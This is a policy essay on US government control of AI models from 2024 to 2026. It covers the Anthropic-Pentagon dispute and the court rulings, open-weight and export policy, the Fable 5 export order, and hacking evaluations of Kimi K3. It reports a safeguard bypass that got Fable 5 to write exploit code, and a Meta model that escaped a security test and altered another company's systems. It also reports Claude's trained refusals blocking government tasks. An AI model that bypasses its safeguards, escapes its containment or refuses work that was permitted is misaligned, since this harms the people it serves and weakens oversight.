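American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). From March 2025 the department used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through other companies' platforms. The department cleared Anthropic for top-secret projects after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for this work was looser than its policy for ordinary customers. It allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence, for example, but always banned the two uses.

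In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a department platform. The department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two bans. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services, so Anthropic's rivals faced the same demand.

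Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said other vendors had never raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the bans. Amodei refused publicly on February 26. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said Anthropic could not "in good conscience" provide the access the department wanted.

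More than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments such as Hegseth's six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and told every company that does business with the military to end all business with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on March 3. The next day Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations, emailed Amodei that they were "very close here", but they never reached a deal.

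OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the break. The two had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff. He was describing a competitor, and his memo does not establish what limits OpenAI could enforce. Some OpenAI and Google employees supported Anthropic in court in their personal capacities.

Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, far more than the $200 million agreement was worth. More than 100 business customers asked what the measures meant for them.

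### What Anthropic could control

Anthropic had less control over Claude Gov than one might expect with a closed model. The table compares Claude Gov with the ordinary commercial version and with an open-weight model that the department runs itself.

| Means of control | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Refusals | Refusals, tailored to government users | Refusals that the user can remove |
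| Monitoring | Anthropic can detect and block misuse | Risk scores that Anthropic cannot see, and no blocking | None by the builder |
| Contract | Usage policy | Looser policy with the two bans | Licence, often without military limits |
| Switching off | Possible | Impossible after delivery | Impossible after download |
| New versions | Anthropic decides | The department tests and approves each one | The user decides whether to install them |

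After delivering a Claude Gov model, Anthropic could not read the department's prompts, change the model or turn it off. It could enforce the two bans only through the contract, and it had no direct way to detect a breach. In this respect, the department's position was much like that of the Chinese researchers who ignored Meta's ban on military use of Llama. But American courts can hold the department to its contracts, and the department needed Anthropic for the next version of Claude.

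The department at first described the technology differently. In a March 2 memo, Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. At a hearing, the government's lawyers argued that AI developers keep "privileged access" because models need "constant tuning", according to Tech Policy Press' *The Problem With AI in War Is Much Bigger Than Anthropic's Fight*. Anthropic denied this, and the government later dropped the claim and argued instead that Anthropic might hide a flaw in a future version.

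The department and its cloud providers test each new version before using it. These tests can miss rare behaviour, so they can't rule out a hidden flaw. But the government conceded that Anthropic's models were no riskier in this way than any other company's, and that it singled out Anthropic because it no longer trusted the company.

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws. Section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems if an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert them. Congress passed it in 2010, mainly out of concern about tampering in global supply chains. Section 4713 of title 41, from 2018, is worded more broadly, covering the risk that "any person" might sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it to spy on users or to deny or disrupt its use. Both laws require the secretary to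 find that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Challenges under section 4713 go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California blocked the section 3252 designation, Trump's order and Hegseth's boycott on March 26, and ruled them unlawful on August 27. She read section 3252 as a law about covert sabotage, whereas Anthropic had openly insisted on contract terms. Michael's four-page memo was dated after Hegseth's announcement and did not discuss less intrusive measures. Michael had also written the risk assessment while negotiating with Anthropic, although the department's rules assign that task to the under secretary for intelligence. The government admitted that no law authorised the boycott.

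Lin also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment. Michael had listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among his reasons for calling it a risk. Anthropic had received no proper notice or chance to respond, which violated its right to due process. Lin added that the government was discussing uses of Anthropic's new Mythos model while calling the company a security threat, and she cited news reports that the National Security Agency had begun using the model. This is good evidence against the claim that officials feared sabotage, though an agency could reasonably trust a model to find software flaws and still not want it in a weapon. Lin did not order the department to keep buying Claude.

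The appeals court was more sympathetic to the government, and on April 8 it refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while it heard the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges considered the financial harm to one company "relatively contained" and did not want to manage how the department obtains AI during an active military conflict. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, called the order a "resounding victory for military readiness" in a post quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

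On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had ample support for seeing a risk. Anthropic admits that it trains restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped the model from doing tasks for government users. A recent dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation had also left the department unsure that the model would work when needed. Katsas rejected the First Amendment claim because, in his view, the department excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions on regulation. He also found that the company had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

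The two courts interpreted some of the same events differently. One refusal involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. In a conversation with a software supplier, an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in the overseas operation, and Amodei later told the department that the company had no objection. Lin saw no attempt to interfere in either case, but Katsas concluded that the department could reasonably worry about the next operation.

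The difference in the laws explains part of the disagreement. Under section 4713, the supplier doesn't have to be an adversary, and a restriction that a builder openly trains into a model could count as manipulating it to deny some uses. Lin's objection is still a serious one, because both laws use the word "sabotage" and a published restriction is not sabotage in the ordinary sense. If the appeals court's reading stands, other suppliers that restrict how the government uses their products could face the same treatment. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a trade group for technology companies, objects to the ruling partly because it creates uncertainty for contractors.

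On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has overturned rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending when the article was published on November 20. The section 4713 designation had remained in force, so the department could keep Claude out of its own contracts and out of contractors' work for the department. Lin's ruling removed the wider measures, including the ban across the federal government.

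### The case for the state

An elected government should decide whether to carry out a military operation that the law allows, because voters can replace a president and Congress can change the law, but neither can replace Amodei. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, filed the only outside brief supporting the department. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business. But he argues that an AI supplier creates dangerous uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful uses of a system that troops rely on.

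A restriction could also keep forces from using a system they need in combat. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of the bans. A ship's crew with missiles approaching would have no time to call. Some autonomy is already necessary in war. In ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz describes Ukrainian weapons that can continue to a target after jamming cuts the link to their operator. Horowitz doesn't object to Anthropic's position, but he criticises the phrase "fully autonomous weapons" because nobody knows exactly what it covers. Officers who are unsure what a contract bans might avoid a system they are allowed to use.

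The democratic argument is a good reason for the department to refuse Anthropic's terms and buy from someone else, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch. The argument doesn't justify punishing the company beyond the loss of that business. The bans had also been in place for about two years, and the evidence before Lin didn't show that they had stopped any operation.

The argument about emergencies applies more to training than to contracts. In an emergency, an officer can break a contract and face the legal dispute later, but can't overrule a model that refuses. Accepting "all lawful uses" would have removed the contractual bans without changing how Claude behaves. The government acknowledged this in court when it said it feared Anthropic might secretly alter the model whatever the contract allowed.

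The demand also assumes that someone reliable decides what is lawful. Opinio Juris' *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails* (2026) raises concerns about how the current administration interprets its duties under international law. If the government interprets the law for itself in a secret programme, outsiders may never be able to challenge that interpretation.

### The case for the builder

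Anthropic trained Claude and has seen it fail. Amodei told the department that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that, if used for surveillance, it might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. He also argued that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible. For example, an agency may lawfully hold far more records than its staff could read, but a model can read and connect them all.

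Michael Dorf, a law professor at Cornell, argues on the legal site Verdict that both uses may already be illegal, mass surveillance under the Fourth Amendment and autonomous weapons under customary international law. He still thinks Anthropic had sound reasons to ask for explicit limits in the contract. A company can act on a breach of its own contract, but it usually has no standing to sue over the surveillance of other people.

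Anthropic's knowledge of Claude supports a warning about autonomous weapons more strongly than a permanent ban, because models improve and the department can run its own tests with its own weapons. A contract could have tied autonomous use to an agreed test of reliability. The argument is also weaker for surveillance, where the greater danger is that Claude works well. Anthropic's objection there is mostly political. The company has no special authority on how Americans should balance privacy and security, though it doesn't need any to decline a sale.

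Refusing may not prevent the use either, because the department can go to a rival, as it did within hours. Anthropic's ban also doesn't cover systems in which a person approves each strike, however quickly. Tech Policy Press alleges that American forces in the Iran war approved targets generated by AI in bulk, while the US military says humans make the final decisions. Both accounts could be true, and such use would not breach a ban on fully autonomous weapons.

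### Open weights as a way around the builder

A government that holds a model's weights needs no permission for a new use and can train away any refusals. The department has had this option at least since Meta opened Llama to US defence agencies in 2024. CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, written before the dispute, says that the department could run open models on its own computers without certifying an outside developer. Several contractors could compete to adapt and maintain the same model. The army already values this kind of independence. It turned down a cheaper bid for a new aircraft partly because the bidder would not provide the technical data others would need to maintain it. An open alternative would also strengthen the department's position in negotiations with suppliers of closed models.

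The dispute does not seem to have led the department to turn to open-weight models. Hegseth spoke of other vendors, and the court papers record plans to remove Claude but no move to open weights. CSIS recommended that the department collect data on where it uses open models, and without such data outsiders can't easily tell how much it relies on them.

The department might prefer another closed supplier for several reasons. Open models are usually some months behind the best closed ones. The department would also have to run the model itself, or pay a contractor to, and fix any problems without the builder's help. The disease agency's trouble with Claude is a small example of why that help matters. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, which raises security concerns. Holding the weights makes a model easier to inspect, but nobody can yet read a large model's weights well enough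 to rule out hidden behaviour. American open models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss and Meta's Muse Spark Open, reduce this worry but are somewhat less capable.

Open weights also wouldn't make autonomous weapons more reliable. The department could ignore the builder's warnings but would have to find the model's weaknesses itself.

### Forcing a builder to supply

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept and prioritise orders for national defence. Hegseth threatened to use it on February 24, but there is no record that he did. Lin thought the threat undermined the designation, since using the act would have meant that Anthropic was essential to national security. A government can need a product and distrust its maker, but it is harder to explain why it would force that maker to supply the military.

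How much the act could have helped the department depends on what the department wanted. Anthropic could remove the two bans from the contract without any engineering, but to remove trained refusals, its staff would have to produce a different model. It is unclear whether the act lets a president order a company to make a product it doesn't sell. The department would also have depended on unwilling engineers at a company it considered a sabotage risk. With an open-weight model, the department's own staff or a contractor could remove the refusals.

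Governments can use the act for less drastic purposes. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI relied on it to require builders of the largest models to report to the government, which CSIS called an unprecedented use of the law. Trump made a vaguer threat in his February 27 post, warning of "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help during the phase-out. In June his administration used a different compulsory power against the company, export control, to restrict access to its models.

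## United States policy from 2024 to 2026: open weights exempted, a closed model withdrawn

The June 2026 export order restricted closed models, although the US government had spent years debating whether to restrict open ones. In his 2023 executive order on AI, President Biden asked the Commerce Department to study models with widely available weights, and NTIA, an agency of that department, published its findings in July 2024. NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* compares three options. The government could restrict the publication of weights, monitor the risks and prepare to respond, or accept and even promote openness. NTIA chose monitoring and advised against restrictions "at this time".

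### Why NTIA chose monitoring

Restriction could mean a ban on publishing, an export control, a licence for anyone who receives the weights, or a staged release that starts with a few users. NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models* gives the example that limits on models trained on biological data could make weapons harder to design. Restricting the most advanced models could also stop rival countries from building on them.

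But limits on releasing weights would make it harder for outside researchers to inspect models, and money and talent might move to countries with looser rules. If other countries kept publishing weights, the danger would remain despite US limits. A badly drawn limit could also miss harm that was already happening. People were making sexual images of children with models far below 10 billion weights, the size at which the government's definition of a dual-use foundation model began.

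Promoting openness, for example through subsidies or government purchases, would help small companies and university researchers. It would also give everyone access to any dangerous abilities the models have, and the government would learn less about the risks than if it monitored them.

NTIA preferred a three-step approach. The government would first collect evidence about open and closed models, such as test results, information from builders and auditors, and signs of harm in the wider economy. It would then evaluate this evidence with help from specialists in fields such as hacking and biological weapons. Finally, it would act on specific risks and keep the option of restricting some classes of model later. NTIA acknowledged that this would need significant investment and could burden small companies.

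This choice was reasonable in 2024, when Kapoor and colleagues had just found that most studies of marginal risk were incomplete. But NTIA did not say how much evidence would justify a restriction, so a later government could wait indefinitely and still claim to follow its advice.

### An export rule that left out published weights

In January 2025, days before Biden left office, the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, an export rule. Much of it concerned chips, but it also put model weights on the export control list for the first time. The weight controls covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The largest version of Llama 3.1, one of the biggest open models of the time, was trained with about 3.8 × 10²⁵, a little over a third of the threshold.

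The rule excluded published weights, however large the model. The department judged that the economic and social benefits of publishing them outweighed the risks for the time being. A licence would also achieve little after publication, since a foreign buyer could simply download the weights. However, a company that needed a licence to send a large model to one foreign laboratory could publish the same model to the whole world without one.

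The department also did not require a licence for the weights of closed models that were less powerful than the best open one, because nobody has a reason to steal a weaker model when a better one is free. Each advance in open models, including Chinese ones, could therefore have exempted some closed models from the requirement.

The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply with it. It said the rule had "stifled American innovation", according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. It also promised a replacement, but Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* found no details of its contents or timing.

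That July, the administration's AI Action Plan called for more investment in open models but left builders to decide whether to publish. According to an analysis on the legal site Just Security, the executive branch has limited money and influence in this area. OpenAI published gpt-oss two weeks after the plan, but it had announced in March that it intended to release an open model, so the release can't be credited to the plan.

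### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work. On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The requirement applied inside and outside the United States, including to Anthropic's foreign employees.

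The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time. It therefore switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter gave no details of the government's concern.

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) describes a more alarming account from David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. Sacks said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that the administration acted only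 after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

Anthropic responded with an argument about marginal risk. It found that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, even its small model Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. If so, attackers who lost access to Fable 5 could still get the capabilities revealed in the Amazon report from other models.

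Anthropic stood to benefit from this finding, and it covers only one technique. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better at hacking than all but the most skilled human experts. A broader bypass could have given the public much of that ability, so officials had reason to take even a small failure seriously. But they could have asked for a test of how far the bypass reached before cutting off every foreign user.

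### Whether using a hosted model is an export

US export law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country, called a "deemed export". The Commerce Department can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately, without the public consultation that a new rule normally needs. Before the June order, the department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Rozenshtein calls the order the first use of export controls to limit access to an AI model.

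Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the government might have tried to control. The weights fit the law best because they are the technology itself, but users of a hosted model never receive them, so a control on weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign staff, including some of those needed to fix the safeguards. The government could instead treat dangerous answers as controlled technology, since the rules cover information needed to develop or use items such as tools for cyberattacks. A ban on all foreign access goes further, and he thinks the government would have to justify it by showing that Anthropic's filters were inadequate.

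*Harvard Law Review* doubts that using a hosted model counts as a release of technology. In 2016 the Commerce Department explained that potential access alone is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. A Fable user sends a question and receives an answer without seeing the weights or source code. The government might reply that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities through distillation. But the deemed-export rules exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled person can reconstruct source code from it.

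The letter had other weaknesses. It relied partly on a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as Russia, China and Venezuela, yet it applied to foreigners of every nationality. The department also could not use the category for model weights, which it had withdrawn with the Diffusion Rule. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which Rozenshtein takes as a sign that existing law did not clearly cover it. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on June 23, a week before the government lifted it.

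The same theory would be harder to apply to an open-weight model. Downloading weights resembles receiving technology much more than asking a chatbot a question does, but export rules exempt software that is already widely available, so the government would have to act before the weights were published.

### What the order achieved

The government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 became available again the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, although it also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The company promised to give the government more early access to future models, faster warnings about failed safeguards, and computing power for official tests and research.

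The order therefore got results in less than three weeks, which no government could have achieved with a model whose weights were already public. It is less clear that the order removed a serious danger, since Anthropic reports that researchers at CAISI had tried both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, argue that foreign customers learned from the order not to rely on American AI. The day after the order, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and advertised it as a model any company could run on its own hardware. Graylin and Rosenwasser say this was no coincidence. Z.ai may have used the order in its marketing, but it must have started building the model before the order. Their own figures show that Chinese open models had been gaining users since late 2024, well before the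 order. By 2026 these models handled about 61% of usage among the top models on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models.

They make a better point about staff. Up to 70% of technical employees at leading American laboratories come from abroad, and a ban on foreigners can stop some of them from working on their own company's model. But their claim that the ban excludes most engineers is too strong, because it does not apply to citizens or permanent residents, and many foreign-born engineers are probably one or the other.

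OpenAI soon faced limits too. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners. According to the law firm Steptoe, about 20 organisations approved by the White House initially received the strongest version. OpenAI said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default".

### Voluntary tests, but only for closed models

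Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order on testing advanced models, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order directs officials to create a classified test of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects sensitive government networks, then decides which models count as "covered frontier models".

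Builders may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The relevant section of the order explicitly does not authorise a compulsory licence for developing or publishing models. The order makes no exception for open weights, and its test covers hacking but not biology.

The exception came in guidelines that officials described to companies on August 4. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the guidelines define a covered model as a closed model with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks. The Wall Street Journal's *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) adds that the tests would probably apply to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while Meta and SpaceX might not have to take part. Chinese open-weight models are also exempt, according to a Bloomberg report cited in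 The Standard's *White House spares Chinese developed open weight AI models*.

During a review, the builder must limit its employees' access to the model, keep it in a high-security environment and record who uses it. Officials want a version as close as possible to the one the public will get. The guidelines do not clearly define "state-of-the-art", and the White House did not plan to publish them. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that they were still secret in September.

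Taking part is voluntary, but executives told reporters that skipping the review would be risky. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* therefore calls the framework voluntary "in name only". After June, builders of closed models knew that the government could shut down a product within hours.

| | Closed American model | Open American model | Open Chinese model |
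|---|---|---|---|
| Government test before release | Voluntary, if state-of-the-art | Exempt | Exempt |
| Withdrawal after release | Possible, as with Fable 5 | Copies remain | Copies remain |
| Better safeguards after release | The builder can apply them to everyone | Users can ignore them | Users can ignore them |

This arrangement gives the government the most say over the models that already have the most safeguards. If the government could test only one kind of model before release, it should choose open ones, because it can still correct a mistake with a closed model after release.

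The exemption has probably made less difference so far than it might seem. The best American open models have been less capable than the best closed ones, so a rule limited to state-of-the-art models might have excluded them anyway. The United States also can't make a company in Beijing submit its model. The exemption will matter much more if an American builder decides to publish a frontier model.

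### Reasons for the exemption

In the *Washington Examiner* opinion article *Trump's AI exemption isn't an oversight gap. It's a national security masterstroke* (2026), the researcher Burak Oktenli defends the exemption. He argues that a test examines one fixed model, but users turn an open model into thousands of variants, so the result could be out of date within days and still give people false confidence. He adds that reviews would cost small American developers more than they could easily afford, which would help China. He would rather test AI systems where people use them, including the systems' tools and permissions.

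Oktenli is right that you can learn little about versions of a model without safeguards from testing the original safeguards. But a tester can estimate what those versions could do, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The cost of testing matters less if only frontier models need it, since small developers rarely build those. Testing systems in use is a good way to protect a bank or a power company from its own AI, but it would miss the systems criminals use, because they won't submit them for testing.

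Competition with China probably mattered too. The newsletter Tech Brew suggests the administration wanted more American open models. A separate article on Just Security argues that shutting down development of American open models would push governments, universities and start-ups around the world towards Chinese ones. This is a strong argument against a ban, but a confidential test of up to 30 days would drive away far fewer users.

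Industry also lobbied for open models. While officials were considering measures against Chinese models, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions, according to Lawfare. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) attributes the exemption partly to this kind of campaigning by Nvidia and a new group called the Little Tech Association. Nvidia had a commercial interest because it sells chips that run open models.

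The exemption may not last. Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that officials told companies they were considering extending the reviews to open models. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) adds that open models might face review if their abilities improved sharply.

### Mark MacCarthy's case against it

Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, agrees that a general ban on open models would be a terrible idea. But he argues that a builder should have to reduce a model's risks whether or not it later publishes the weights. His example is Meta, whose closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got out onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta then planned to publish the weights of a newer version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy sees no sense in dropping the test for the newer model just because people will be able to download it.

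He also rejects the argument that safeguards are pointless in open models because users can remove them. He says people can also defeat the safeguards of closed models, through fine-tuning or distillation. This comparison is weak, because the builder of a closed model may notice such attempts and can respond. A better reply is that safeguards in open models still hinder casual users.

MacCarthy accepts that tests have little force unless the government can ban a model that fails. Critics object that people around the world would copy the weights within minutes, so a ban would stop only those who obey the law. MacCarthy replies that most users get models from websites such as Hugging Face or run them on American cloud services, which the government can regulate. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, also thinks export controls can still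 work after publication if the government applies them at the right points.

Such a ban would not stop a foreign army or a criminal group with its own hardware. MacCarthy recognises this limit and proposes both cooperating with China and requiring every model to pass American safety checks before its builder can sell access in the United States. He believes the exemption removes a reason for China to cooperate.

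His case for testing open models is stronger than his case for banning them. A test before publication would give defenders a warning even if the government had no power to stop the release. It would also help when the government wants a model published, because officials could tell hospitals and software companies which weaknesses to fix first.

### Whether the evidence now calls for action

The United States has partly followed NTIA's advice since 2024. CAISI tests open-weight models, including Chinese ones, and publishes some of its findings. But NTIA said effective monitoring needs information on both open and closed models, and under the August guidelines the government asks only the builders of closed models for early access. The guidelines therefore depart from NTIA's plan on monitoring, though both leave open models unrestricted.

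The evidence of danger from hacking is much stronger than it was in 2024. Anyone can now download Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose hacking abilities are similar to those the government kept from foreigners in June, and attackers already use cheaper open models. Under any reasonable reading, this meets NTIA's condition for acting on a specific risk, although it remains unclear how much open weights add to the attacks.

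The evidence is less clear in biology, where high scores on written tests may not predict success in the laboratory. But a government that waits for proof of harm could act too late, so biology's absence from the executive order's test is a serious gap.

NTIA warned that restricting American open weights would achieve little if other countries kept publishing theirs, and since then the most capable open models have mostly come from China. Stronger evidence of danger therefore does not automatically justify a restriction. It does make a much stronger case for testing models, warning defenders and speeding up repairs. Whether the government should also stop an American release depends on the model's marginal risk, which it can estimate only by testing the model first.

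### A request to pause cryptography research

In December 2026, press reports described a government request that concerned research rather than a release. According to unnamed sources in a New York Times article, the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their work on breaking encryption and to limit any further research to a small team that coordinated with the agency. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the article.

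*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) gives a similar account, though VandeHei does not know whether every company agreed. He reports that the companies had not broken the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power, and that intelligence officials feared China might steal the work. He adds that the administration had already rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and compares the process to "a secret regulatory regime".

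On December 8, the NSA disputed reports of a pause (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). Outsiders can't easily tell which account is right. Secrecy can keep details of a weakness from attackers, but it also makes it hard to judge whether officials treat companies fairly.

On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. They had told the government promptly and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They announced no pause, but Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that they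 will not publish their methods.

The companies defended the research, arguing that finding a weakness early gives defenders time to act. They test their models' cryptographic abilities before releasing them. Both companies plan to move their own systems to the newer standards in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended. They also noted that "American labs are not the only research labs". A pause in the United States would not stop researchers elsewhere from finding the same weaknesses, so its value would depend on how quickly banks, governments and websites replace the vulnerable encryption.

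## Kimi K3: a Chinese open-weight model and Washington's response

The United States has even less control over models that foreign companies publish. On July 16, 2026, Moonshot AI in Beijing announced Kimi K3, a language model with 2.8 trillion weights. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* reports that the model scored near the top of industry benchmarks and cost far less to use than comparable American models. At first, customers could use it only through Moonshot's service. American officials accused Moonshot of copying an American model and threatened sanctions before the company published the weights on July 27, as it had promised.

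### A licence written for hosting companies

The published files take up 1.56 terabytes, so running Kimi K3 requires expensive hardware, and most users will rent access to the model from a hosting company. A licence clause quoted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) requires any business that sells access to models to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using Kimi K3 commercially if its group's revenue exceeds $20 million over any 12 months. For Kimi K2, released in July 2025, Moonshot asked only that very large commercial users display the model's name.

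The blog Interconnected calls the threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. The clause does not apply to a company that runs Kimi K3 only for its own staff.

Moonshot can probably enforce this clause better than Meta could enforce its ban on military use, because hosting companies advertise the models they sell and have money to lose in a lawsuit. But the clause protects Moonshot's income and does nothing to prevent misuse. On the day Moonshot published the weights, seven providers were offering Kimi K3 through OpenRouter, most at Moonshot's own price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. This doesn't seem to have ruined Moonshot's own service. Its revenue from paid access has reportedly tripled since the release, as the law professor Chinmayi Sharma (2026) notes in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*.

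### What the British and American testers found

AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3's hacking ability on July 23, four days before anyone could download the model. Their main test, Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench, gives a model a known flaw to turn into a working attack. It uses 41 flaws found since 2023 in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. According to TechInformed, the benchmark grades 16 separate abilities, from reaching the flawed code to arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target.

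The percentages in the table come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, and the steps come from NIST. The network attack is the same 32-step simulation that AISI used to measure the capability lag.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Arbitrary code execution, out of 41 flaws | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
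| Average step reached in the network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 was better at hacking than any other open-weight model the two institutes had tested, but it was far behind the leading closed models. It completed the network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone gave it initial access.

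Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The institutes had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public gets those models with the safeguards on. The table therefore compares the models' abilities, and an attacker who can't get past a closed model's filters may find Kimi K3 more useful despite its lower score. Kimi K3 offered less of an advantage over GLM-5.2, which people could already download and which also rarely refused.

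The results are preliminary. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, the institutes ran only a few tests, and they based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone. Exploiting browser flaws is also a demanding speciality. The attackers of autumn 2026 mostly used familiar weaknesses, so a model can help attackers like them without producing a complete attack on Chrome.

Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* supports the ranking. The firm found Kimi K3 much more reliable on long tasks than the open models it had tested before, because the model kept track of an attack across several systems and recovered from failed approaches. Kimi K3 made progress on Irregular's harder FrontierCyber tests but had no confirmed successes.

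The institutes' finding that Kimi K3 was "significantly below" the frontier was reassuring for only a few months, because the model's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, reached the level of Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's tests that December.

### Did Moonshot copy an American model?

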